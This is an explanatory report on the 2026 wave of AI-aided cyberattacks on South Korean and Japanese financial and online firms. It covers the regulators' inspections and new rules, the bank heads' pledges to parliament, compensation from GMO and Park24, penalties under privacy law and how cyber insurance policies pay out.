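The commission followed the order with a 12-item security check. 도 reported that the check covered all 555 financial firms and ran until October 8. The Straits Times' *South Korea, Japan buffeted by hacks as AI lowers bar for cybercriminals* (2026), a Reuters story, described it as a self-assessment but said that industry associations, regulators and executives of the affected firms had to complete it. 도 is probably right about which firms were covered, because the commission released results for all 555. The associations may have passed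 the form on to their members.

Neither account lists the 12 items, but the most common failings suggest what some of them were. Firms had not installed the latest security patches, did a poor job of managing systems that their makers no longer supported, or had no round-the-clock monitoring. The check found 425 firms adequate and 130, nearly one in four, in need of improvement. Electronic payment companies and online lending platforms had relatively many weaknesses.

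Attackers can exploit a missing patch without AI. Shin Jin-chang, the commission's secretary general, said it was very painful to find firms neglecting the basics after so many inspections. The earlier inspections followed a data leak at Lotte Card and the alarm over Mythos, according to *"16개사 10만건 정보 유출에 CEO 책임 강화 검토"…금융위, 2차 긴급 대응 회의* (박, 2026).

### What the bank heads promised parliament

On October 19 the heads of the five largest banks testified together at a parliamentary audit for the first time since 2022. Three of the banks had leaked customer data, while Woori and NH NongHyup had come under attack without a known leak. Two reports of the hearing, 박's *"연임 자격 있나"…5대 은행장, 국회서 해킹 피해 사과* (2026) and Lee's *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (2026), give these pledges:

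- Lee Hwan-ju of KB Kookmin promised enough money and staff to deal with AI hacking.
- Jung Sang-hyuk of Shinhan promised to invest in security at a level the public would find acceptable.
- Lee Ho-seoung of Hana promised a larger security budget, more staff and AI-based security systems.
- Jung Jin-wan of Woori promised stronger security systems.
- Kang Tae-young of NH NongHyup promised to upgrade a monitoring system that the bank had built in 2022.

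The reports give no amounts, headcounts or dates for any of this. 임 (2026) complained in a column four days later, *4년 만에 나란히 선 은행장들이 남긴 것*, that the answers mostly repeated plans the banks had already announced and that lawmakers had failed to get deadlines from them.

KB Kookmin's head said the bank faced about 50,000 attacks a day, while Woori's head put its daily figure at more than 200. The gap is so wide that the banks are almost certainly counting different things. One may include every automated probe of its systems, and the other only the attempts its staff looked into.

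South Korea's five major banks and three internet-only banks budgeted 397.8 billion won for information security in 2025 and spent 274.4 billion, or 69% (이, 2026, *5대 은행장, 4년 만에 국감 증인 동시 출석…해킹 사고·보안 투자 도마*). They had spent 74.5% of their budget in 2023 and 70.8% in 2024. KB Kookmin spent only 58% of its 2025 budget and NH NongHyup 53% (임, 2026, *4년 만에 모인 5대 은행장…해킹 사과·이자 장사 해명 '진땀'*).

The eight banks left about 123 billion won unspent, roughly as much as Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana spent together. A bank's promise to increase its budget means little if it doesn't spend the budget it already has. Some of the money may have gone unspent for harmless reasons, such as a delayed project or a cheaper contract, but the hearing did not establish whether that was the case.

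Lawmakers also asked how long the banks had taken to notice the attacks. Shinhan took 15 hours and 26 minutes, and Hana took 41 hours and 44 minutes. KB Kookmin was attacked on September 27, and a second attack two days later exposed 81 customers. The bank took about 80 hours to confirm signs of a leak, according to Kim Yong-man, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party. Lee Hwan-ju accepted that the bank had been too slow. The pledges were at least aimed at a real weakness, since more staff or better detection could plausibly have shortened these delays.

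None of the five banks appears to have disclosed by early December what it had spent, whom it had hired or which AI systems it had installed. Seven weeks is too short to judge a large project, but a bank could have announced a budget or a hiring target in that time.

### From instructions to rules

According to 도 (2026), in *37개 금융사 정보유출 47.3만건⋯금융권 580곳 보안 전수점검*, 37 financial firms reported 40 incidents between September 30 and November 3, with about 473,000 records leaked. The leaks now included account numbers, which the authorities had not found in mid-October, but the authorities still knew of no leaked account passwords.

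Thieves had also taken about 1 billion won (roughly $740,000) from small cryptocurrency exchanges, payment companies and online lending platforms. The money came from accounts where the companies pool customers' funds, and no individual user was known to have lost money.

Lee Eog-weon told the industry on November 5 that, even after his October order, many of the incidents had come through weak points in outer systems. In some cases, a second company in the same group had not prepared enough after the first was breached, and was breached too. This is a poor result for the order, but the rise from 16 firms to 37 may make it look worse than it was, because attackers could have got into some of the 37 before October 4.

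The commission has now ordered a larger inspection of about 580 firms. It covers every system reachable from outside, including staff and partner systems and test and temporary servers. A firm that finds a serious flaw must immediately stop the affected service and cut off outside access. It may restart an important service before fixing the flaw only if a quick fix is difficult, other controls are in place and the chief executive approves.

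That last condition addresses a weakness of the October ban. A bank can still keep a risky system open because the business needs it, but its chief executive must now approve that decision and take responsibility for it.

The firms had until November 30 to inspect the outside connections of systems on their official registers. They have until December 31 to inspect unregistered systems and their internal controls. The unregistered systems are probably less well guarded, but firms need more time to inspect them because they have to find them first.

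On November 18 the commission and the Financial Supervisory Service published a draft rule, which 이 described in *대형 금융사 보안 취약점 점검 연 2회로…IT자산 관리 의무화* (2026). All financial firms and electronic finance companies would have to list their IT assets, rank them by importance and name a person responsible for each. Large firms would undergo vulnerability tests twice a year instead of once. The regulators want the rule to take effect in the first quarter of 2027 and planned to apply the urgent parts, including the more frequent tests, as guidance from late November.

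The draft came about six weeks after the first emergency meeting. It partly addresses the complaint that the regulators had no legal basis for their demands. The commission also wants the power to order firms to fix serious flaws and to fine those that refuse.

### Responsibility and candor

The threat to punish repeat incidents gives banks a strong reason to act on a warning the same day. But a warning exists only if an earlier victim has reported what happened, and the same threat can make that victim hesitate, because a prompt, detailed report that helps other banks may also give the regulator evidence of neglect.

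Kim Yong-man said that KB Kookmin had notified the Financial Supervisory Service just before the legal deadline, and cited a tip that an executive had ordered staff to delete logs and cover up the attack. Lee Hwan-ju denied giving such an order or hearing of one. The allegation is unproven, but if a bank deleted its logs, other firms would lose the details they need to recognize the same attack.

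A second problem with punishing firms that knew of a flaw and left it open is that a firm can avoid learning of flaws by not looking very hard.

The commission tried to deal with this in November. According to *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준* (2026), Lee said that it would take voluntary efforts to find and fix flaws into account, and would be strict with firms that ignored known risks or caused incidents by checking only on paper. Firms must record what they inspected and the grounds for their conclusions. After any future incident, the regulators will ask whether the inspection was real. The duty to list all IT assets should also make it harder for firms to claim they did not know about a system.

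The Financial Supervisory Service had taken a similar approach with 491 electronic finance companies. It was considering lighter sanctions for those that made firm-wide improvements and threatened strict action over superficial fixes and repeated incidents, according to Herald Business' *FSS holds virtual meeting with 491 electronic finance firms*.

These offers reward a firm for finding its own flaws. They are less clear for a firm that has already lost data and is deciding how much to disclose. A bank's lawyers would want to know how much a quick and complete report would reduce the penalty, and they can't work that out from a promise to take effort into account. Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, asked for clearer standards on when firms must report signs of a serious intrusion. That would help by leaving less to the firm's judgment.

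### Self-checks and outside tests

The commission needed something it could run across 555 firms in a few days, and a self-assessment is quick. A firm can use one to find a missing patch on a system it knows about, but is much less likely to find a forgotten server, or a login check that staff believe works and an attacker knows how to skip.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said the bank incidents showed the need for stronger controls and "more rigorous testing" as AI improves, The Straits Times reported. South Korea already required financial firms to have an external body look for vulnerabilities at least once a year and send the results to the authorities. The Financial Supervisory Service also ran blind penetration tests in the first half of 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Chanjin Inspects Financial Sector Penetration Testing Site*. Defenders in these tests get no advance notice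 of the details of the simulated attack.

These tests may have failed to prevent the breaches partly because their scope was too narrow. The commission now wants to require the annual assessments to cover every outside connection related directly or indirectly to electronic finance, which suggests that they had left some out. A bank that thoroughly tested only its internet banking would not find flaws in its loan agents' lookup service.

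Another reason is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Over five years, simulated attacks on 20 banks turned up 4,770 flaws, of which 109 were still open in October, according to figures that the lawmaker Park Sang-hyuk presented. The banks had fixed almost 98%, but the remaining flaws average about five per bank, and an attacker may need only one. The planned fines for leaving serious flaws open could help as much as the extra tests.

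The November inspection also begins as a self-check. Inspectors from the Financial Supervisory Service and the Financial Security Institute, the sector's security body, will visit a firm if its self-check looks poor or finds a serious flaw. A firm that misses a serious flaw but writes a tidy report could therefore escape a visit. Random visits would address this better, though the authorities would need enough inspectors to make a visit a real possibility across 580 firms.

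The twice-yearly tests will at first apply only to firms with at least 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) in assets and at least 300 employees. Yet 10 of the 37 firms breached by early November were electronic finance companies and only four were banks. The known thefts of money were at small companies. The commission says it will extend the requirement as the sector gets ready.

Even a test every six months leaves long gaps if attackers scan continuously. 정 (2026) wrote in the headline of *'체크리스트'로는 못 막는 AI 해킹…"실시간 탐지 의무화해야"* that checklists can't stop AI hacking and that the state should make real-time detection mandatory. That would be a large change for some firms, since the 12-point check had already shown that they lacked round-the-clock monitoring.

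### What one firm can defend on its own

Chung Kwang-min, a professor at POSTECH, a South Korean science university, argued in 홍's *해킹 터지면 '반짝' 관심⋯사이버 보험 실제 수요는 제자리걸음* (2026) that no single company can block all automated attacks just by investing more. Breaches used to come from poor management or from insiders, he said, but automated attacks now move within seconds. He wants firms to keep investing and the government to require everyone to meet a level of security suited to these attacks.

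The day after the bank heads testified, Han Byung-do said the banks could not put the whole blame on AI (라, *한병도 "5대 은행 해킹, AI 탓으로만 돌릴 수 없어"*, 2026). He said they had left known flaws open, some had cut their security budgets in 2026, and word of suspicious activity had taken more than three days to reach a bank's head.

These breaches may have been avoidable, even though Chung is surely right that perfect defense is impossible. KB Kookmin had two days between the first attack and the one that exposed 81 customers. If the bank had responded faster, it might have protected them without help from the government or other firms.

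A bank's security spending is only a rough guide to how well it is protected. NH NongHyup used an even smaller share of its security budget than KB Kookmin did and had no known leak. Woori's head said his own bank escaped because of luck. Five banks are too few to show a pattern, but their results don't suggest that spending the full budget makes a bank safe.

Chung's argument is strongest on the things that a firm cannot buy for itself, above all early warning from other victims. Shinhan disclosed its breach on October 1, four days after the first attack on KB Kookmin, according to Lee's *Lee orders thorough probe into data breaches at local banks* (2026). If KB Kookmin had recognized the attack and shared the details immediately, other firms would have had a few days to check their own staff and loan-agent systems. (It is unclear whether Shinhan's data had already gone by then.)

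The commission is building a system through which large firms will share attack methods, attackers' internet addresses, exploited flaws and malicious software with the whole sector. A trial is due in December and full use in the first quarter of 2027. The methods and flaws will probably be more useful than the addresses, which attackers can change in minutes, as the Japanese case that involved 326 addresses in about 40 minutes suggests. Smaller firms will also get a service that continuously looks for vulnerabilities and proposes fixes.

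The commission also wants firms to use AI in their own defense. Because the network separation rules make it hard to run outside AI services on internal systems, it has set up a task force on lifting them entirely. This is the riskiest part of its response, because network separation helped keep attackers out of core systems while they were getting into the systems around them. The task force is considering replacements such as zero trust, in which a system verifies every request, even one from inside the company's network. Firms would have to get those checks right on their core systems, and several failed to do so in the autumn on a staff app or a lookup service.

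## What breached companies owed customers and regulators

A breached company first pays for an investigation and repairs, and notifies the people whose data leaked. It loses business while its services are down. Later it may have to compensate customers, pay a regulator's penalty and defend lawsuits. Insurance repays some of these costs, depending on the policy.

By early December 2026, companies in both countries were paying for the earlier items, while fines and court awards were still only expected.

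| Cost | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repair | Under way; GMO Internet is replacing its platform | Under way; banks have raised next year's security budgets |
| Notification | Under way, cost unknown | Under way, cost unknown |
| Lost business | GMO stopped a service; amount unknown | Shinhan suspended the affected services; amount unknown |
| Compensation | GMO and Park24 have offered payments | Banks have promised it; no known payouts |
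| Penalties | None known | None known |
| Lawsuits | No known awards | A law firm has sought plaintiffs; no known awards |

### What GMO offered its customers

GMO Internet, a subsidiary of GMO Internet Group, made the most detailed offer. Attackers had broken into its Onamae.com Desktop Cloud service, which rents out Windows desktops that customers use to run foreign-currency trading software. The attackers took the brokerage account logins that many customers had saved there.

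One customer, a company worker in her 20s, lost 4.3 million yen (about $26,000), nearly everything in her account. *Forex Scam Victims Demand Answers after GMO Internet Attack* (2026), a Jiji Press story, reports that someone made about 50 trades in roughly three minutes at around 5 a.m. She discovered the loss on the morning of October 22. GMO had begun shutting down its servers at 4 a.m. on October 21. Her server may still have been running, but the shutdown could not have stopped an attacker who had already copied her login and used it from another computer.

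On October 24 the company announced its terms, which 春夏冬 (2026), in *GMO「お名前.com デスクトップクラウド」不正アクセス 全利用者に5000円、攻撃者から金銭要求*, set out:

- every current customer of the service gets 5,000 yen (about $30), whether or not they lost money;
- customers whose accounts the attackers used get back their actual losses, including trading fees;
- customers who move to a replacement service get it free for six months.

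The loss payments cover misuse of the leaked logins, and the free service compensates for the outage. The 5,000 yen is for inconvenience and worry, which could come from either.

GMO will pay for a trade only if its own investigation finds that the customer did not authorize it. Customers must show when the trade took place and how much they lost, and ask their broker to cancel the trade or refund them. GMO deducts any refund and pays the rest. If the broker refuses, GMO pays the whole eligible loss.

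GMO's offer covers the theft much more fully than the outage. It excludes losses from market movements, missed profits and other indirect damage, so a customer who could not close a position during the outage and lost money when the exchange rate moved would probably get only the 5,000 yen and the free service.

By November 13, GMO customers had applied for about 3 billion yen in compensation (林, 2026, *「お名前.com」不正アクセス、補償申請約30億円に GMOインターネットが決算説明会で謝罪*). GMO expected direct costs of 3.05 billion yen (about $18 million), but the total was not final, and the company left its full-year forecast unchanged.

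The goodwill payments are a small part of this. GMO listed 26,739 servers as possibly affected, so the payments would cost about 134 million yen if each server had a different customer. ABC News' *Japanese online service company GMO apologizes for security breaches and promises compensation* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports more than 26,000 "cases", but GMO had not confirmed a break-in on every server it counted.

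GMO refused to pay a $50 million ransom, nearly three times the direct costs it now expects. The company reasoned that paying would not guarantee that the attackers deleted the data or stopped misusing it. The attackers had threatened to keep placing harmful orders in customers' accounts at more than 70 brokers and other firms, so GMO could have paid the ransom and still owed compensation.

Other costs are harder to measure. GMO decided not to restart the old platform and has to redesign its security. Its shares fell almost 16% on October 26, according to *Japan companies compensate users as cyberattacks buffet economy* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The drop cut GMO's market value by roughly $400 million. Shareholders bear that loss, which may partly reflect their expectation that GMO will lose customers.

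GMO's chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, took a 30% pay cut for three months. He admitted that the company had received internal warnings about the weakness and failed to act on them properly. Customers who sue over losses that GMO's offer excludes could use that admission to argue that the company was negligent.

### Park24 and the price of a leaked record

Park24, which runs the Times car-sharing service, said on October 23 that it would pay customers 3,000 yen (about $18) each for a data leak alone. According to 春夏冬, the leak included 1.46 million images of driving licenses. Park24 expects an extraordinary loss of 5.5 billion yen (about $33 million) from compensation and its response to the attack. If each image belonged to a different person and all of them were paid, compensation would total about 4.4 billion yen, or 80% of that loss.

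Park24's bill is larger than GMO's even though no one has reported thefts from its customers' accounts. A small payment to everyone can cost more than full repayment to a few hundred people. (The Straits Times reported no evidence that the attackers used AI against Park24.)

Park24's rate would be very expensive for companies with larger leaks. At 3,000 yen a record, SOURCENEXT's leak of 22.51 million records would cost about 68 billion yen, or roughly $400 million. A company could reasonably argue that leaking a name and an email address warrants a smaller payment than leaking a driving license. It could also follow the South Korean banks, which have so far offered nothing to customers who have not lost money.

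Park24 also said it would stop keeping images of identity documents after verifying a new customer. Keeping old images is expensive at 3,000 yen each.

Neither company's offer reveals much about what a provider owes when an outage stops another business from operating. Nissui, which had to halt shipments when IDC Frontier's cloud went down, would have to rely mainly on its contract for any compensation, and such contracts often cap what the provider pays.

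### The South Korean promise of full compensation

When Shinhan Bank disclosed its leak on October 1, its head, Jung Sang-hyuk, said the bank would fully compensate customers for damage caused by the leak, according to 임 (2026), in *신한은행, 2만5000명 정보 유출…정상혁 "피해 전액 보상"*. He did not say what counted as damage. Other banks made similar promises, but by October 6 they still had no criteria for paying. 박 (2026), in *'정보만 유출돼도 보상?'…AI 해킹에 뚫린 은행권, '전액 보상' 기준은 아직*, expected them to work out the scope and procedure for compensation with the regulators.

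The heads of KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana promised in parliament on October 19 to fully compensate customers who suffered secondary harm, according to 이데일리's *KB국민·신한·하나은행장 "정보유출 고객 2차 피해 시 전액 보상"* (2026). Secondary harm means a further loss, such as money sent to a phone scammer who used the stolen data. This may be narrower than Jung's first promise, because "damage caused by the leak" might also include the distress of losing control of one's income and loan details.

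The promise may be generous to a customer who can prove a large loss, but most of those affected would get nothing unless they were defrauded. It also leaves out people who are not customers, such as the KB Kookmin employees and Busan Bank contract developers whose data leaked.

### Whether a leak alone counts as harm

South Korea's privacy law lets each victim of a data leak claim up to 3 million won (about $2,200) without proving how much they lost, if the organization leaked the data deliberately or through negligence. The organization has to prove that it was not at fault, and the court sets the amount.

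In practice, awards have been far smaller. Courts have often awarded victims 100,000 won (about $74) each, according to *은행권 '해킹 피해'에 집단소송 움직임…1인당 배상액 얼마나* (조, 2026). Examples include a 2014 leak at three card companies, a 2016 attack on the online retailer Interpark and a 2024 leak at the travel agency Modetour.

A leak does not guarantee compensation. In December 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court rejected a claim for 300,000 won over a leak at Happy Campus, holding that the law does not require payment when the victim has clearly suffered no harm. It said courts should consider what kind of data leaked, whether outsiders could see it and whether further harm is likely.

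On that test, Shinhan's customers have a fairly strong case. An intruder deliberately took their data, including incomes and loan limits that are useful for fraud. The leak also included 66 resident registration numbers and 97 identifiers that companies use to recognize the same person across services. Someone who had only a name and telephone number leaked would have a weaker case.

By October 7, a Seoul law firm was recruiting Shinhan customers for a lawsuit and considering claims of 100,000 to 300,000 won each. It charged 10,000 won to join and 10% of any award. A customer who won 100,000 won would keep about 80,000 won ($59), which may be too little for many people to bother joining.

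If all 25,000 affected customers won the usual 100,000 won each, Shinhan would owe 2.5 billion won (about $1.9 million). The three largest breached banks together spent nearly 50 times that amount on information security in 2025. Such lawsuits would therefore give a large bank little reason to spend more on security, especially if few customers join.

Mediation has not produced quick payments after other large leaks. One mediation body proposed 100,000 won for each victim of a leak at the online retailer Coupang, and another proposed 300,000 won for each victim of one at SK Telecom. Both companies refused, as the law allows.

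Lawmakers asked the bank heads on October 19 to consider compensating customers for the leak itself. A fixed payment, like Park24's, would spare customers a lawsuit and settle the issue quickly. But it would also go to people whom the Supreme Court might regard as unharmed, and a bank might fear setting a precedent for every later leak.

### Tracing a phone scam to one breach

A customer who loses money to a phone scammer can easily prove the loss from bank records, but also has to show that the scammer used data from this breach. 뉴스토마토 expected the difficulty of proving that link to cause a long struggle over compensation.

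A scammer who knows someone's name and phone number could have gotten them from Coupang, SK Telecom or many other places. A call that comes a week after the Shinhan leak is weak evidence that the information came from that leak, because scammers were calling people before it.

The stolen Shinhan data included the loan limit the bank had calculated for each applicant. If a scam caller quoted that exact figure, Shinhan would be a likely source, and a recording of the call would be good evidence. The best proof would probably come from the police finding the stolen file on a scammer's computer, but a victim can't make that happen.

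Even under the rule that makes a company prove it was not at fault, a bank could admit its security was poor and still argue that the scammer had bought the customer's details from someone else.

GMO's customers are in a better position than phone scam victims because their brokers have records of each trade, and 50 trades in three minutes look very different from most people's normal activity. A phone scam often leaves only a transfer that the victim made willingly, and a bank might argue that the victim should have been more careful.

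Lawmakers wanted the banks to design a procedure that takes the difficulty of proof into account. A bank could, for example, presume that its leak caused a scam if the caller used details that match the stolen data, unless the bank can show that the details came from another source. It would then pay for some scams its leak had not caused. That seems reasonable because the bank promised full compensation and knows exactly what leaked, while the customer usually does not. Without such a rule, the banks could end up paying very little despite their promise.

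### Penalties under the privacy laws

South Korea's revised privacy law took effect on September 11, 16 days before attackers first reached KB Kookmin. It allows fines of up to 10% of a company's total revenue in certain serious cases, such as repeated leaks or those caused deliberately or through gross negligence. It also makes the chief executive ultimately responsible for protecting personal data, according to 도 (2026), in *개보법 강화 직후 시중은행 줄줄이 정보유출⋯제재 여부 촉각*.

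This maximum may not apply to the banks, because a separate law on credit information takes priority for the financial data they hold about individuals. Shinhan therefore reported its leak, which affected 25,000 people, to the Financial Supervisory Service. As of October 2, the privacy regulator had received KB Kookmin's report of a leak affecting 119 people, but no report about Shinhan's.

An official at the agency said it would investigate Shinhan if the Financial Supervisory Service's inspection found matters outside the credit-information law. The agency would decide whether the revised privacy law applied only after that inspection, and the inspectors would not say how long they needed.

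If the law does apply, the size of a fine will depend heavily on what the banks knew. Han Byung-do's claim that they left known flaws unfixed might support a finding of gross negligence. An ordinary mistake that was promptly fixed should not bring a fine near the maximum.

Japan's privacy law has relied more on orders. Amendments that took effect in December 2020 set a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $600,000) for a company that disobeys an order from the Personal Information Protection Commission. A company that leaks millions of records can avoid that fine by then obeying the regulator. The maximum fine is also less than 2% of the loss Park24 expects from its breach, so the cost of keeping customers' goodwill is likely to matter more to a large Japanese company.

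No regulator in either country appears to have fined a company under these laws for the autumn breaches by early December. That is not surprising after about two months, particularly in South Korea, where authorities first had to decide which law applied.

### What Fitch expected

Karen Wu, the Fitch analyst who saw no material financial losses in mid-October, thought the risk could grow if criminals used the stolen data for phishing, including by text message. She expected higher security spending across the sector, in addition to penalties and compensation costs, Claims Journal reported.

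In early December, her view of the losses still looked right for the large banks. The known thefts, about 1 billion won in total, were at much smaller companies, where a loss that would barely affect a major bank could be serious.

The extra security spending was the first of her predictions to come true. By November 16, banks had raised their information-security budgets for 2027, in one case to 2.8 times the previous level, according to 류 (2026), in *탈탈 털린 은행권, 계정·접근관리 대수술*. Hana had begun introducing a system that limits what each account can do and records its use, which addresses the weak access controls the attackers exploited.

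Japanese companies face similar pressure. Shoichi Arisawa, an analyst at IwaiCosmo Securities, told Reuters that companies already had standard protections, so strengthening them further could be quite expensive. Companies will have to pay much of that cost every year, unlike a goodwill payment.

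## What a cyber insurance policy pays for

A cyber policy repays only some of the costs of a breach. Large companies rarely publish their policies, but Japanese insurers publish summaries of the ones they sell to smaller firms. Aioi Nissay Dowa and Mitsui Sumitomo, which belong to the same insurance group, offer nearly identical policies to chamber of commerce members with annual sales of up to 100 billion yen (about $600 million). Aioi Nissay Dowa's *サイバー保険制度* (2024) and Mitsui Sumitomo's *サイバープロテクター* (2024) give the terms for policies starting from April 2025. NTT セキュリティ・ジャパン's *SOC in Pocket 付帯サイバーリスク保険の解説* (2026) describes a much smaller policy that Tokio Marine provides to companies that use a security service from NTT.

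### From discovery to payment

If a retailer insured by Aioi Nissay Dowa discovers that someone has copied its customer records, it has to tell the insurer without delay. If it waits, the insurer can deduct its resulting losses from the payout.

Aioi Nissay Dowa passes cyber claims to a central team that works with law firms and IT companies. Mitsui Sumitomo offers a coordinator who stays with the client from the first response to the end. Both insurers can refer clients to investigators and call centers. When specialists are in short supply, this help may be worth as much to a small firm as the payout.

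The retailer hires the investigator itself. In Mitsui Sumitomo's nine-step process, the client reports the incident in step one, pays the specialist in step seven, claims the money back in step eight and receives it in step nine. The retailer therefore needs enough cash to cover the investigation before the insurer pays anything. It also needs the insurer's approval before spending money on an investigation, consultants or goodwill payments, so hiring someone overnight and calling the insurer in the morning is risky.

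The investigator works out how the attacker got in and what they took. The retailer needs this to secure its systems, and the insurer needs it to decide the claim. Tokio Marine requires clients to submit details of the attack.

A company may have to pay for an investigation that finds no attack. The broader of the two chamber of commerce plans pays to investigate a suspected attack only if the warning came from a public body, the company's security contractor or the insurer. IPA's October advice on searching logs went to all companies, so it probably doesn't count as a warning about one company's systems. A company that followed the advice, found a strange login and hired a specialist could well have to pay the bill itself if the login proved harmless.

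The insurer then decides whether the policy covers the loss. It checks whether the policy lists that type of event, whether any exclusion applies, and what the client knew when the cover began. A company that found an intruder in October and then bought insurance would get nothing for that intrusion.

If customers demand compensation, the retailer has to negotiate with them itself, but it should consult the insurer before agreeing to pay. Aioi Nissay Dowa may refuse to reimburse any amount that the client agreed to pay without approval and did not legally owe. Under such terms, a public promise of full compensation like the one the South Korean banks made could be expensive.

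Finally, the retailer sends in its bills and the insurer pays. Holders of the Tokio Marine policy have three years to claim. A large breach may produce bills for much of that time because lawsuits continue long after the investigation, which ends within weeks or months.

### First-party and third-party cover

Cyber policies typically pay damages for data breaches, recovery costs and profits lost in disruptions, according to Claims Journal's *AI-fueled Cyberattacks Drive Claims Surge at Japan Insurers* (2026). Aioi Nissay Dowa sets a separate limit for each kind of cover:

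| Cover | What it pays for | Highest limit available |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party | Damages owed to others and the cost of lawsuits | 1 billion yen |
| First-party: response | Investigation, notices, call center, goodwill payments, repairs | 500 million yen |
| First-party: lost profit (optional) | Profit lost and extra costs during an outage | 100 million yen |
| First-party: stolen deposits (optional) | Money that fraudsters take from the client's bank accounts | 5 million yen |

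Each limit applies to the whole policy year as well as to a single incident, so the insurer will pay for a second attack in the same year only up to the amount left after the first.

Some costs are capped below the policy's overall limit. The chamber of commerce policies pay at most 30 million yen (about $180,000) for repairing systems, whatever the overall limit for response costs. That may not cover recovery from a ransomware attack. IT之家 reported in *网络攻击、数据泄露频发，日本企业投保网络安全保险需求激增* (2026) that, in a Japanese police survey of organizations hit by ransomware, 60% of cases cost more than 10 million yen to recover from and several cost more than 100 million. A company with a 100-million-yen repair bill would have to pay at least 70 million itself.

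The cheaper basic plan doesn't pay for repairs. Unless the client adds an option, it covers response costs only when data may have leaked or the incident has harmed someone else. If attackers only lock a company's own files, the basic plan may pay nothing.

The Tokio Marine policy is narrower still. It pays up to 3 million yen per client, with no deductible, and its response cover excludes goodwill payments and lost profit. All clients also share a 300 million yen cap, which 100 full payouts would use up.

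A vendor and its clients need different kinds of cover for a breach at the vendor. Both chamber of commerce policies cover leaks of customer data that the policyholder had entrusted to another company. A smaller firm in the position of Scala Communications' clients could therefore claim on its own policy, even though the attackers never accessed its systems.

The vendor would need an extra option, because the standard policies exclude liability for systems that a company runs for others. In Mitsui Sumitomo's example, this option raises the yearly premium for a software developer with sales of 1 billion yen from about 250,000 yen to 1.45 million yen. The increase is presumably this large because a flaw in the developer's product could harm many of its customers.

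### Outages and waiting periods

Under the optional cover for lost profit, the insurer multiplies the revenue the client lost in an outage by a profit rate, then subtracts any regular expenses the client avoided. The payment can also cover fixed costs that continue during the outage, such as rent.

The policy has a waiting period of 12 hours. The insurer pays only if an outage lasts longer than that without a break, so a shop whose website fails for ten hours on its busiest day gets nothing.

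The cover extends to outages at a data center or cloud provider that the client uses, so it fits an attack like the one on IDC Frontier's cloud. It probably wouldn't have helped the businesses waiting for Nissui's frozen food, because their own computers and cloud services were still working. The policies also exclude failures of electricity, telephone and internet services outside the client's control.

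Aioi Nissay Dowa does not sell lost-profit cover to banks, software companies or shops that sell mainly online. An outage can stop these businesses almost completely, so some of the firms that need the cover most cannot buy it.

Lost-profit cover is expensive for what it pays, even for an eligible business. In an example from Mitsui Sumitomo, a food manufacturer with sales of 1 billion yen pays about 83,000 yen a year for up to 100 million yen of third-party cover and another 100 million yen for response costs. Adding 10 million yen of lost-profit cover raises the annual premium to about 272,000 yen.

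The policies may not cover profits lost during a precautionary shutdown, such as the one at NTT Solmare's e-book store. They treat the expense of suspending a service as a response cost, but lost-profit cover applies when systems stop working because of a sudden, unforeseen event. An insurer could argue that a shutdown the client chose doesn't qualify, though the client could reply that the attack forced it to shut down.

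### How the payout is calculated

The basic calculation is:

payout = min(limit, max(0, covered loss − deductible))

The insurer pays the part of the covered loss that exceeds the deductible, up to the policy's limit.

In an invented example, a retailer leaks 1 million customer records and has an outage lasting several days. It spends 30 million yen on the investigation, 50 million on notices and 500 million on goodwill payments of 500 yen each, and loses 60 million in profit. The total is 640 million yen (about $3.9 million).

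The retailer's policy covers all of these costs, with a deductible of 10 million yen and a single limit of 500 million. The 630 million yen left after the deductible exceeds the limit, so the insurer pays 500 million and the retailer pays 140 million, including the deductible.

Now suppose that the policy has a lower limit of 100 million yen for goodwill payments. The retailer still spends 500 million on them, but only 100 million counts toward the covered loss:

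| Million yen | One limit of 500 | Extra limit of 100 on goodwill payments |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | 640 | 640 |
| Covered loss | 640 | 240 |
| After the deductible | 630 | 230 |
| Insurer pays | 500 | 230 |
| Retailer bears | 140 | 410 |

The retailer's share nearly triples, and the overall limit of 500 million yen no longer matters. A company that looks only at that limit could badly overestimate its cover.

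The lower limit also affects whether the retailer offers goodwill payments at all. Without them, it would pay only the 10-million-yen deductible. Offering customers 500 million yen costs the retailer an extra 130 million under the first policy and an extra 400 million under the second. Without such a limit, an insurer would cover most of what its client chose to give customers, which helps explain why insurers want to approve these payments in advance.

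Aioi Nissay Dowa and Mitsui Sumitomo instead set a limit per person, repaying up to 1,000 yen for each individual affected by a leak. They would cover the retailer's 500-yen payments in full. If it offered 3,000 yen per person, as Park24 did, it would have to pay at least 2,000 yen itself. The insurers don't cover vouchers that customers can spend only with the retailer.

Separate limits can increase the client's total payout. Suppose the retailer had Aioi Nissay Dowa's highest limits for response costs and lost profit, with the 10-million-yen deductible applying only to the response costs. The insurer would pay 500 million yen of the response costs and the full 60 million in lost profit, or 560 million in all. If the retailer sold mainly online, it could not have bought the lost-profit cover and would get 500 million.

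The hypothetical limit is realistic for Japan. Claims Journal puts standard total limits at about 100 million to several hundred million yen per contract, while IT之家 reports that many companies choose between 500 million and 1 billion yen.

Goodwill payments make up a smaller share of the cost of a small leak. Aioi Nissay Dowa estimates that a leak of 10,000 records would cost about 25 million yen. Nearly half of this would pay for a call center with five operators for two months, and about a quarter would pay for sending each customer a 500-yen gift card.

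### Ransoms, fines and neglected security

None of the three policies reimburses a ransom. A company insured under any of them would have to bear the full cost of a payment like the $50 million that GMO refused to make. The broader chamber of commerce plan can help a victim that refuses to pay, because it covers the cost of restoring locked or destroyed data, up to the 30-million-yen limit.

The policies also exclude fines. Mitsui Sumitomo's broader plan does pay for lawyers and other help when a regulator opens an investigation that the client must cooperate with, but it excludes routine inspections and inquiries into a whole industry. It would not cover a check of every firm in a sector, like the one South Korea's regulator ordered in October.

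It is harder to judge whether poor security would rule out a claim. Neither brochure lists a missing patch or a weak password as a reason to refuse one, and a policy that excluded every mistake would be of little use. For damages and response costs, both brochures exclude losses from breaking the law deliberately or through gross negligence. The terms for lost profit are stricter and exclude losses from gross negligence by the company's management even if no law was broken.

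A company that overlooked one server among hundreds should therefore have a good claim, but one whose managers knew about a serious flaw for months and did nothing is in a much weaker position. In a case like GMO's, an insurer would want to know who received the internal warnings and how clear they were.

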